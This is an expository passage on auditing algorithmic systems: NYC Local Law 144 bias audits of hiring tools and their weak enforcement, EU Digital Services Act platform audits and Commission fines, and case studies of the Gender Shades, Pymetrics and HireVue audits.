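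Neither percentage is a good measure of discrimination. The low ratio in DCWP's example is for Native American women. The tool advanced 7 of the 17, and advancing one more would have raised their ratio to about 0.90. Groups this small can easily have a low ratio by chance, so the 53 per cent may look worse than it is. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by sex alone.

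The rules also let an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In DCWP's example, the 17 Native American women make up less than 1 per cent, so the auditor could have left out their ratio with a short justification. Every remaining ratio would have been above 0.8. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20 per cent of the ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. Leaving out a ratio based on 17 people is statistically reasonable, but if auditors do it every year without combining the years, the audits will not show how the tool treats Native American women.

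The 96 per cent figure may be too favourable because employers with good results have more reason to publish. One employer removed its report before the students began their search, and a saved copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Auditors interviewed for a companion study described clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. In several audits, more applicants had missing information than complete information. The summary must give the number of these applicants, but the auditor leaves them out of the ratios. DCWP does not let auditors use software to guess people's race or sex, which avoids errors but leaves the information missing.

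Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing applicants could change the results. Suppose $n$ applicants are known to be women, the tool advanced $s$ of them, and the sex of another $x$ applicants is unknown. If all $x$ are women, the women's true selection rate must lie between

$$
\frac{s}{n+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}.
$$

The lower figure assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the higher one that it advanced them all.

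In the first section's example, the tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.8. Suppose there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be as low as $40/150 \approx 0.27$, if none advanced, or as high as $90/150 = 0.6$, if all did. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. A ratio of 1.2 would mean that the tool selected women at a higher rate than men, so the published figure of 0.8 cannot establish which group the tool favours.

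This method keeps the men's rate at 0.5. If some of the 50 are men, their rate changes too, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be anywhere from 0.52 to 1.30.

Most audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants reported ratios above 0.8. If all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. A milder assumption is that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example, 25 of the 50 would then be women, and the women's ratio would lie between 0.64 and 1.04. Under this assumption, 28 per cent of the ratios in the study could have been below 0.8.

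Neither figure estimates how many tools violate the four-fifths rule. Even the milder one counts a ratio as possibly low if it would be low had the tool rejected *every* group member whose details were missing, which is unlikely. The researchers preferred the extreme assumption for their main results because earlier research suggested that people who withhold their details differ from those who give them. Still, the calculation shows that many audits could not support the reassurance readers may have taken from them.

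Auditors could reduce the uncertainty a little by publishing how many of the missing applicants advanced, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If 22 of the 50 advanced, they did about as well as everyone else. If only 5 advanced, the auditor has a reason to find out why.

### The State Comptroller checks the city's work

In a December 2025 audit, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's office called DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

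DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where the companies posted the results. They write for the blog of DCI Consulting Group, which carried out a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and gains business if employers take the law more seriously.

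The 17 possible violations are unproven, and one company may account for several. The comparison still suggests that DCWP missed faults in the documents it reviewed. DCWP did not use its written procedure for such reviews or consult the city's technology office. All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, so neither review could show how many other employers had failed to publish a required audit.

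The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mainly on complaints to find violations. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line, to report problems with hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

Better call handling would solve only part of the problem. DCWP asks complainants for the tool's name and type and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant whose employer posted no audit and sent no notice is unlikely to know that the employer used a tool, so the worst violations are the least likely to produce a complaint. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the head of DCWP, told the city council in June 2025 that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints, but this is weak evidence that employers are complying.

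Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, also explained why DCWP had done so little. The agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and the administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources to gain that expertise. DCWP took what she called an "education-first approach".

Wright and colleagues had understood the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that DCWP could do so but rarely did. The auditors' reading seems better, because the law lets the city's lawyers bring any court action needed to correct a violation and does not require a complaint first.

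DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, consult the technology office and check whether employers renew their audits each year. It refused to research why there were so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 possible violations. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it cannot find out whether non-compliance is widespread without doing some of the work it refused to do.

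### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became head of DCWP in January 2026 and has been more aggressive than his predecessor. His first priorities were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026).

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has shown that it can win large penalties in hiring cases. Its *DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers* reports that an employment agency that charged job seekers illegal advance fees has been ordered to pay more than $2.2 million in penalties and about $980,000 to the people it charged. That case did not involve Local Law 144. An applicant rejected by an unaudited tool usually has no evidence to show, unlike someone who knows they paid an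 illegal fee and can produce a receipt.

By November, DCWP had more money and staff, and a new Research and Analytics Division that could help with the lack of expertise Mayuga had named as the agency's main difficulty. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early interests and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

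No penalty under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by early December 2026, almost three and a half years after enforcement began. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote their paper. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) picked out three developments in AI employment law, and its example from New York City was still the Comptroller's criticism of DCWP rather than a penalty.

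New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees. The study could be useful if the city collects information from employers that outsiders cannot get, starting with how many employers use these tools.

### Whether the law has reduced discrimination

No study has measured whether the audits have made hiring tools fairer. Wright and colleagues argue that researchers cannot measure this from the published audits, because employers choose whether to publish and nobody knows how many tools are missing. A rise in the average published impact ratio could mean that tools had become fairer, or that employers with bad results had stopped posting them.

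Researchers could avoid the problem by measuring employers' decisions directly. They could send matched applications from invented men and women to employers in New York and in a similar city without an audit law, and see whether the gap in employers' responses to men and women changed more in New York. They would have needed to start before July 2023 to measure the effect of Local Law 144, but they could still run this test in the next city or state that passes such a law.

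The law may have had some effects that the audits don't show. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it complied by not using automated tools for jobs in New York, though it used them elsewhere. This reduces discrimination by tools, but the recruiters who replace them may discriminate more or less than the tools, and no law requires an audit of the recruiters.

Some of the problems in New York come from the auditing rules, but others come from the law's scope or weak enforcement and would arise even if every audit were excellent. The evidence therefore does not show that bias audits are ineffective.

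| Problem | Main cause | Would strict enforcement of the present rules solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| An employer gives the tool slightly less weight and needs no audit | Scope | No, if its description is true |
| An employer falsely describes how it uses the tool | Scope and enforcement | Yes, if inspectors can see how recruiters work |
| An employer with a covered tool posts nothing | Enforcement | Yes |
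| An auditor invents scores for the test | Auditing | Only where enough real records exist |
| Pooled data hide one employer's results | Auditing | No |
| Many applicants' race or sex is missing | Auditing | No |
| An employer keeps a tool with a ratio of 0.5 | No pass mark | No; this depends on discrimination law |

Broadening the law's scope would make its other problems easier to see. Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any tool that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the agency before using a tool, and the agency to publish all audits in one place.

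Their proposals would cost employers more, because the wider definition would cover tools that have little influence on who gets hired. A cheaper change would be to require every employer that uses a scoring tool to file a short public statement that either links to its audit or gives its reason for not needing one. DCWP could then observe recruiters at work at some of the employers that claim an exemption.

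## Audits of large online platforms in the European Union

The European Commission publishes a list of the companies that need an audit under the EU's Digital Services Act, whereas New York City does not know which employers need one under its own law. The listed companies run online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok, Amazon and Google Search. All of them use algorithms on a large scale to rank search results, recommend videos, choose advertisements or remove illegal posts. Each company must pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance with the act and publish the report.

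Outsiders can see when an audit is missing. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published one by December 2025. The analysis compares 23 audits, but KPMG audits platforms itself, so it has an interest in the system appearing to work well.

### One audit cycle

The social network X went through its second cycle in 2024 and 2025.

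1. **Risk assessment.** At least once a year, a platform assesses the *systemic risks* of its service, such as the spread of illegal goods or harm to children, and takes steps to reduce them. It must consider how its recommendation, moderation and advertising systems contribute.
2. **Choice of auditor.** X hired the accounting firm BDO. The Commission's *delegated regulation* on audits, which fills in the details of the act, tells platforms how to verify an auditor's skills and independence, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*.
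3. **Audit.** BDO examined the period from August 2024 to June 2025. For each duty, an auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the overall opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend measures and a timetable, under the part of Article 37 that *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces.
4. **Reply.** The platform has a month to carry out the recommendations or explain why it will not. X (2025) gives the date of BDO's report as 1 September 2025.
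5. **Publication.** The platform publishes its risk assessment, the audit and its reply within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information, but regulators get the full versions.
6. **Enforcement.** The Commission can demand more information, open proceedings and fine the platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The auditor's opinion does not bind it.

X's reports appeared in late November 2025, when the earliest events they covered were 15 months old.

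The Commission reads the documents. It cited AliExpress's own risk assessment when it opened proceedings against the marketplace (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission opens formal proceedings against AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*). Scott's *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025) reports that the Commission and national regulators searched the first round of assessments and audits for common risks. But KPMG traces the Commission's 15 investigations to companies' answers to the Commission's 58 requests for information. Neither KPMG nor Scott names an investigation that began with an audit opinion. Such a case would be the best evidence that audits help regulators decide what to investigate.

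### What the auditors concluded

According to Albert (2025), *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, the large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The consultancy FTI audited X. Of these 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second round.

| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
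| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Readers can learn very little about a platform from the overall opinion, because a negative conclusion on any one duty makes it negative. If a platform had 75 duties and an independent 6 per cent chance of failing each, it would have a 99 per cent chance of a negative overall opinion. Auditors also apply the rule differently. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives X a negative overall opinion although it reaches no negative conclusions, because BDO could not judge ten duties that the Commission was investigating. The auditor of Facebook and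 Instagram had the same problem but gave no overall opinion. The number of negative opinions also depends on how they are counted. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 of the first 19 reports as negative, while KPMG counts 16.

The conclusions on individual duties are more useful, and they improved in the second round. Some of the improvement probably reflects changes that auditors had asked for, but the percentages exclude duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, four services were new that round, and X's negative conclusions disappeared when it changed auditors. Wikipedia's share of negative conclusions rose from zero to 23 per cent, the highest of any service. KPMG's method may exaggerate that rise, because Wikipedia's auditor judged whole articles of the act and KPMG counted each judgement once for every duty in the article.

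The third round of reports was still coming out in early December 2026, and nobody had published totals. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that platforms now discuss generative AI across all kinds of harm, whereas most had called it an emerging threat a year earlier.

#### Clear duties and vague ones

In the second round, auditors were much more critical of some duties than of others.

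| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what happened to the content they reported, and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect the privacy, safety and security of minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

The first duty is fairly easy to check, because an auditor can look up when somebody reported a post and when the platform answered. Auditors failed 43 per cent of services on it, up from 15 per cent a year earlier, so they will criticise a paying client when the evidence is clear. On the two risk duties, they mostly commented or reached no conclusion. Platforms might be better at assessing risks than at answering users, but auditors also have far less to measure them against, because the act does not specify how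 much risk is too much.

Audits also found that some platforms' published figures on content moderation did not match their internal data, which outsiders could hardly have discovered. Critics have long regarded platforms' transparency reports as public relations because nobody could verify them. Zornetta (2026) sees the audits as a remedy for this weakness.

### Testing paperwork and testing algorithms

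Auditors can check whether a platform has a procedure and follows it (a *control-based* test), or examine the results directly, for example by checking how staff handled a sample of user complaints (a *substantive* test). KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that auditors used substantive tests, alone or combined with control-based ones, for 79.5 per cent of their procedures. They did so largely because platforms' controls were too new to rely on.

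A substantive test can still miss many failures. Suppose an auditor samples 60 user reports and finds that the platform answered all of them on time. If the platform answered 5 per cent of all reports late, a sample of 60 would contain no late answers about one time in 20. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is no higher than 5 per cent, but a platform that receives 10 million reports a year could still have answered up to 500,000 of them late.

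A substantive test also does not necessarily involve an algorithm. The act's specific rules on recommendation systems require a platform to explain the main factors in plain language, let users influence them where there are options, and offer at least one version that does not use profiling. An auditor can pass a platform on these duties without finding out what the system recommends. In the second round, no service failed them, though many still did not explain how much weight each factor had.

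The act's risk duties cover problems such as a system pushing harmful videos to teenagers. According to Albert, auditors reviewing these duties in the first round largely checked whether a platform had documented its process and linked each risk to a countermeasure. The act also requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches a feature with a critical impact on risks. At least three auditors advised their clients to write clearer rules on when an assessment is needed, but did not say whether any particular launch should have triggered one.

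An auditor could test the system itself by creating accounts that mimic 14-year-olds, using them to watch videos for some weeks, and counting the harmful recommendations. Researchers do this kind of work without a platform's permission, and a paid auditor could also compare the results with the platform's internal data. It is hard to establish how often auditors have done so. Solarova and Pecher (2026) compared selected audit reports on profiling minors, recommendation systems and targeted advertising, and write that little is known about how auditors work or how effective they are. Albert adds that the reports are generally vague about methods and evidence.

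BDO's audit of X shows how much can depend on what the platform tells the auditor. For 14 duties, X reported that nothing relevant had happened during the audit period, so BDO checked only how the process was designed, not whether it worked. One of these was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It would be surprising if a platform of X's size had no such users in ten months, and X's records of removed posts could have shown whether it had any.

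The previous year's auditor, FTI, did more of its own checking. Its report on X, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), describes a test of X's tool for reporting illegal content. X had told FTI that the tool worked only in the EU, but FTI found that it worked worldwide. FTI also found signs that X applied its rules differently to accounts with many followers.

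### Comparing the opinions with the Commission's findings

If audits detect breaches, auditors should have criticised the platforms that the Commission later found at fault. By July 2026 the Commission had issued three fines under the act: €120 million for X, €200 million for Temu and €550 million for AliExpress (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). Temu had published no audit by the end of 2025, so the table shows X and AliExpress, together with the Commission's most recent case against Meta.

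| Platform | Duties | Auditor's conclusion | Commission's later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Design that does not deceive users, a searchable archive of advertisements, data for researchers | None (BDO, 2025) | Fine, December 2025 |
| AliExpress | Assess and reduce risks | None (KPMG, 2024) | Fine, July 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram | Assess and reduce risks | None (EY, 2024) | Preliminary finding on scam advertisements, December 2026 |

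The comparison gives no detection rate at all, because the auditors had declined to judge every one of these duties.

The problems were fairly obvious. AliExpress failed "in multiple ways" to assess the risk of illegal products diligently, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* (2026) lists inadequate staffing, the effect of the recommendation and advertising systems, and flawed measurement among the problems. At Meta, the Commission found that millions of scam advertisements had been seen billions of times in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Meta can still contest this finding.

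#### Why auditors decline to judge

The gaps follow from a policy of the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong. The group advises auditors in many cases not to reach a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating. Its reason is that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor has not seen. BDO gives the same reason in its report on X. Albert suspects that auditors also fear being sued if the Commission later contradicts them.

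The policy goes further than this reason justifies. BDO could have checked whether entries in X's advertisement archive were complete without seeing the Commission's file. An auditor could report its own tests and warn that the Commission might know more. FTI did roughly that in 2024, when it judged compliance with duties under investigation and added that its report did not prejudge any proceedings. Albert also cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the law allows auditors to withhold an opinion for this reason. By December 2025 the Commission had not taken a position.

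In the first round, auditors reached no conclusion on more than one duty at nine of the 19 services. In the second round, Zalando, Facebook and Instagram had the highest shares of duties without a conclusion, between 17 and 20 per cent. Zalando's auditor gave insufficient evidence as the reason, rather than an investigation.

#### What a match would prove

FTI's audit of X offers a better test, but the outcome depends on pending European Commission decisions. FTI gave X negative conclusions on assessing and reducing systemic risks. It found that X had not properly examined how its recommendation system affected those risks, and that X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but could not produce it. FTI also found that X did tell people what happened to the content they reported. In August 2025 the Commission was still investigating all of these duties, so its decisions could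 eventually support or contradict FTI's conclusions.

Even then, agreement between FTI and the Commission would be weak evidence that FTI is good at finding breaches. FTI started work in March 2024, three months after the Commission opened proceedings over X's risk management, so it knew which area to examine. The Commission can also read the audit before it decides.

A disagreement between an auditor and the Commission would also be hard to interpret. The auditor may pass a platform for having a documented process, while the Commission fines it because the process did not reduce the risk. BDO warns that different but acceptable benchmarks can produce materially different results. The auditor and the Commission may also have examined different periods, and the platform may have changed its system in between.

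The Commission could get clearer evidence by investigating a random sample of the duties that auditors have passed, using the auditors' own criteria and covering the same period. Like the re-checks in Gujarat, this would show how often a positive conclusion is wrong.

### Criticisms and replies

#### Platforms help to set the standard

BDO's report makes X responsible for interpreting the act and "developing benchmarks, as needed". Facebook's privacy assessments had the same weakness (see the section on who pays the auditor). KPMG found that many platforms' benchmarks in the first round were ambiguous or impossible to test. Platforms also decide how to describe their own risks. In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledges that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce. But Scott and Jahangir found that the assessment mostly treats them as content made elsewhere, although the Commission is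 investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, generated such images.

In *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (EDRi, 2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law concludes that the risk assessments in their current form are unlikely to make platforms meaningfully accountable.

Auditors reply that the law is vague and that they need more guidance. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most platforms now measure themselves against these, according to Scott and Jahangir. An outside standard makes it easier for an auditor to reject a client's argument, though a determined auditor can do so without one. Pornhub refuses to verify every visitor's age because, it says, visitors would move to less safe sites. FTI rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, but Pornhub has still not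 introduced the checks.

#### Platforms choose their auditors

After FTI's critical report, X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired BDO, whose industry body advises auditors not to judge compliance with duties under investigation. Albert asks whether this amounts to "audit capture". The change of auditor alone doesn't prove that X wanted a gentler one, since some EU audit rules require companies to rotate auditors, but it meant that no further negative conclusions followed.

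The act limits conflicts of interest. An auditor may not accept a fee that depends on the result, audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, or sell it related services in the 12 months before or after the audit. However, an auditor can word its declaration of compliance loosely. In FTI's declaration for X, the 12-month promise covers the staff who worked on the audit but does not clearly cover the whole firm. These rules also do not stop a platform from replacing an auditor it dislikes.

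As part of a settlement of some of the Commission's charges, AliExpress must report regularly to an independent monitoring trustee, who reports to the Commission every year, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*.

Platforms have responded more readily to the Commission than X did to FTI. After being fined, X submitted an action plan, which the Commission approved in July 2026 (MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). Temu has promised to examine whether its recommendation system spreads illegal goods (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). Meta's commitments became binding in November 2026 and give it four months to make it easier to report illegal content and contest moderation decisions (the European Commission's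 *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

#### Readers see an edited report

Platforms can remove trade secrets and details that would weaken their security from the public versions of their audit reports. The public version of FTI's report also leaves out the names of the audit team and the documents meant to prove its expertise, which FTI offered to share privately on request. Regulators can read the full report, so redactions affect enforcement less than outside scrutiny. Researchers can't judge how thorough an audit was if both the sample size and the test are redacted.

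The published reports are still useful for comparing platforms, as DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* does for the ways social networks let influencers declare paid posts. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, the Commission is now collecting evidence to evaluate the whole act. It could use this evidence to decide whether auditors may keep declining to judge.

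### Data for outside researchers

The act relies on researchers as well as paid auditors. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data for studying systemic risks. They can ask a platform for data that are already public on its service, such as posts and how many people viewed them. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, funding and plans for keeping the data secure. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data or propose an alternative.

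The detailed rules for the second route took effect only in October 2025, and X reported no requests under it during BDO's audit period. The first route has been open for longer, but platforms have resisted it, and the Commission fined X partly for obstructing researchers. Auditors gave no negative conclusions on data access in the second round of audits, though KPMG notes that they tested it only to a limited extent.

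The AI Act as adopted in 2024 has no counterpart to Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Hartmann and colleagues want the AI Act to give researchers and campaigners access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems. They also want campaigners and investigative journalists to have access to data under the Digital Services Act. They argue that paid auditors mainly check compliance, while outsiders look for harm that the rules may not mention.

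In the running example, a researcher who suspects that LinkedIn shows the employer's job advertisement to fewer women than men can apply for LinkedIn's internal data, because LinkedIn is on the Commission's list. But if the employer's own tool ranks the women who apply below the men, the AI Act gives the researcher no right to see the tool's scores.

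## Case studies of single AI audits

Studies of whole audit schemes, such as those in New York and the EU, seldom show what an organisation did to a particular system after a bad result. Researchers can follow a single audit further, from the decision to start it through to any repair.

| Audit | Who started it | What the auditors examined | Reported change | New measurement by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
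| Face analysis by three companies, 2017 | Academics, uninvited | The software's answers | All three released new versions | Yes, in 2018 |
| Pymetrics' hiring games, 2020 | Pymetrics and a university, by contract | Code, documents and some data | None | No |
| HireVue's video interviews, 2020 | HireVue | Documents and interviews | Several, including how it scores short answers | No; a different audit began in 2023 |
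| Nine Dutch government algorithms, 2022 | The national audit office | The algorithms and the controls around them | The government promised repairs | Apparently not of all nine |
| Barcelona's employment agency, 2026 | An EU-funded research project | Five years of records | None | No |

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++) that guesses whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. The researchers worked uninvited, with only the black-box access of an ordinary customer.

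"Gender Shades" tested three commercial products that classify faces as male or female, using portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by sex and skin type. In April and May 2017, the products misclassified between 6 and 12 per cent of all the faces. They misclassified almost none of the lighter-skinned men, but between 21 and 35 per cent of the darker-skinned women.

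Photo quality could have explained part of this gap, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. The researchers therefore analysed the South African portraits separately, since these were similar in quality to the European ones. In this group, Microsoft's software misclassified 24 per cent of the darker-skinned women and none of the other people.

The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. All three companies released new versions within seven months. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They used the same photographs and added Amazon and Kairos, which were not named in the first study.

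| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2017 | Same, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

Microsoft's errors on the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the test fell from about 56 to 4, a drop far larger than chance could explain. It is less certain that the audit caused the improvement.

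Comparing the companies that the first study named with those it did not gives only weak evidence of the audit's effect, because nobody had tested the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, in 2017. If Amazon's software had misclassified half of darker-skinned women that year, its error rate would have fallen by 19 percentage points without any audit, about as much as Microsoft's. The researchers also picked the two companies for specific reasons rather than at random. They chose Amazon because police forces were using its face recognition, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study. A stronger design would have tested all five companies in 2017 and named three of them, chosen at random.

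Other evidence does suggest that the audit prompted the improvements. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, and all three companies improved most on the group the study had highlighted. The companies also competed with each other, so none would have wanted to be the last to fix the problem.

Amazon's later results are also suggestive. After the follow-up had named Amazon and the company had updated its software, *Saving Face* (2020) tested several products on a different set of photographs. Amazon's error rates for its best and worst groups differed by half a percentage point, compared with 19 points for Clarifai, which neither earlier study had tested. Because the photographs were different, the results cannot show exactly how much Amazon had improved.

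#### What the repairs left out

*Saving Face* also found that Amazon's and Microsoft's products still had large gaps between groups on tasks other than guessing sex, so companies may repair only what an audit has publicly measured. This matters because guessing sex is a fairly minor use of face analysis. Police are more interested in whether two photographs show the same person, and a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest.

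IBM's figures show why outsiders should repeat the measurement. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident. Raji and Buolamwini found an error rate of 17 per cent. Both figures can be correct, but a customer who uses every answer will get results closer to 17 per cent.

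While trying to repair its software, IBM collected photographs from the website Flickr to get more varied training data. The people in the photographs had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

In June 2020, during protests over racial inequality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law on face recognition. Campaigners had cited *Gender Shades* for two years by then, but the protests were probably the more immediate cause of these decisions.

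### Pymetrics

Pymetrics sold a hiring test based on computer games. An employer's best staff, usually 50 to 100 people, played 12 short games, and a model learned how their play differed from that of other people. Applicants then played the same games, and the model recommended those who played most like the employer's best staff.

The company said it released a model only if it satisfied the four-fifths rule. To check this, it tested each model on a group of earlier players, typically more than 10,000, who had given their sex and race.

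In 2020 Pymetrics paid researchers at Northeastern University to verify that it did what it claimed. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* how they tried to stay independent. The company paid the university in full, as a grant, before seeing the findings. The researchers did not tell Pymetrics which tests they would run, and they could publish bad results after giving it 30 days to fix the problems. Wilson has published the contract and the budget in *Algorithm Audits*, so outsiders can check these terms.

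The researchers examined the code behind seven models that Pymetrics had built for clients, and had full data for one of them. They found that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and that the models did not use sex or race as inputs. They also posed as a dishonest client by entering manipulated data about its staff, but could not get a biased model past the check.

The researchers found that the software did not prevent Pymetrics' own data scientists from skipping the check and releasing a model anyway. To guard against this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the researchers considered reasonable protection.

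The auditors concluded that Pymetrics had passed, subject to a long list of limitations. The contract ruled out any challenge to the four-fifths rule, and the audit did not examine whether the games predict how well someone will do a job. It also left out the yearly checks that Pymetrics said it ran on real applicants. The audit therefore established that the company tested its models as it claimed, but not that employers rejected men and women at similar rates.

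The audit also did not cover combinations of sex and race, although *Gender Shades* had shown how much they can matter. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and a model advances 50 white men, 45 white women, 45 Black men and 37 Black women. The impact ratio is 0.86 for women and 0.86 for Black applicants, so the model passes on both, even though Black women advance at only 0.74 times the rate of white men. According to Wilson and colleagues, Pymetrics was interested in testing combinations, but it would sometimes have had to choose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators did not require, which could have led to a legal dispute.

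The company's main public account of the audit is the paper, which four Pymetrics employees co-wrote. They contributed to the background and discussion but did not alter the results, and the researchers wrote a separate final report without them. Pymetrics' role in writing about its own audit is bound to attract suspicion, but the paper describes the audit's exclusions at length.

### HireVue

HireVue sells software that scores recorded job interviews. In 2020 it hired ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's auditing firm, to examine one use of its ready-made tests, in which employers rank early-career candidates. The highest-ranked candidates get an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked are rejected, and a person reviews the rest.

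ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) calls its audit of HireVue's software "an extended conversation". ORCAA read HireVue's documents and asked the company's staff, a client, a researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software could fail. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, ORCAA did not analyse HireVue's data independently or test the models directly.

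The conversation still revealed a difference between ethnic groups in how often HireVue's software set aside a video for a person to score. The software set aside about 5 per cent of videos, for example because the candidate was inaudible. The groups differed mainly because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue then let the algorithm score these answers, and the gap closed.

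That does not show that minority candidates were better off. A person might have scored a short answer more generously than the algorithm does, and ORCAA reports no comparison of the two. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's own account of which repairs were complete.

The audit excluded the tests that HireVue designs for individual clients, which can predict sales figures or performance reviews. Brookings considers these tests more likely to be biased. ORCAA warned that the use it examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, but HireVue's press release (2021) called it "a representative use case" and quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case, so the typical case may have been easier. Readers needed ORCAA's caveat to judge that, but Brookings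 reports that HireVue required them to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see the full document.

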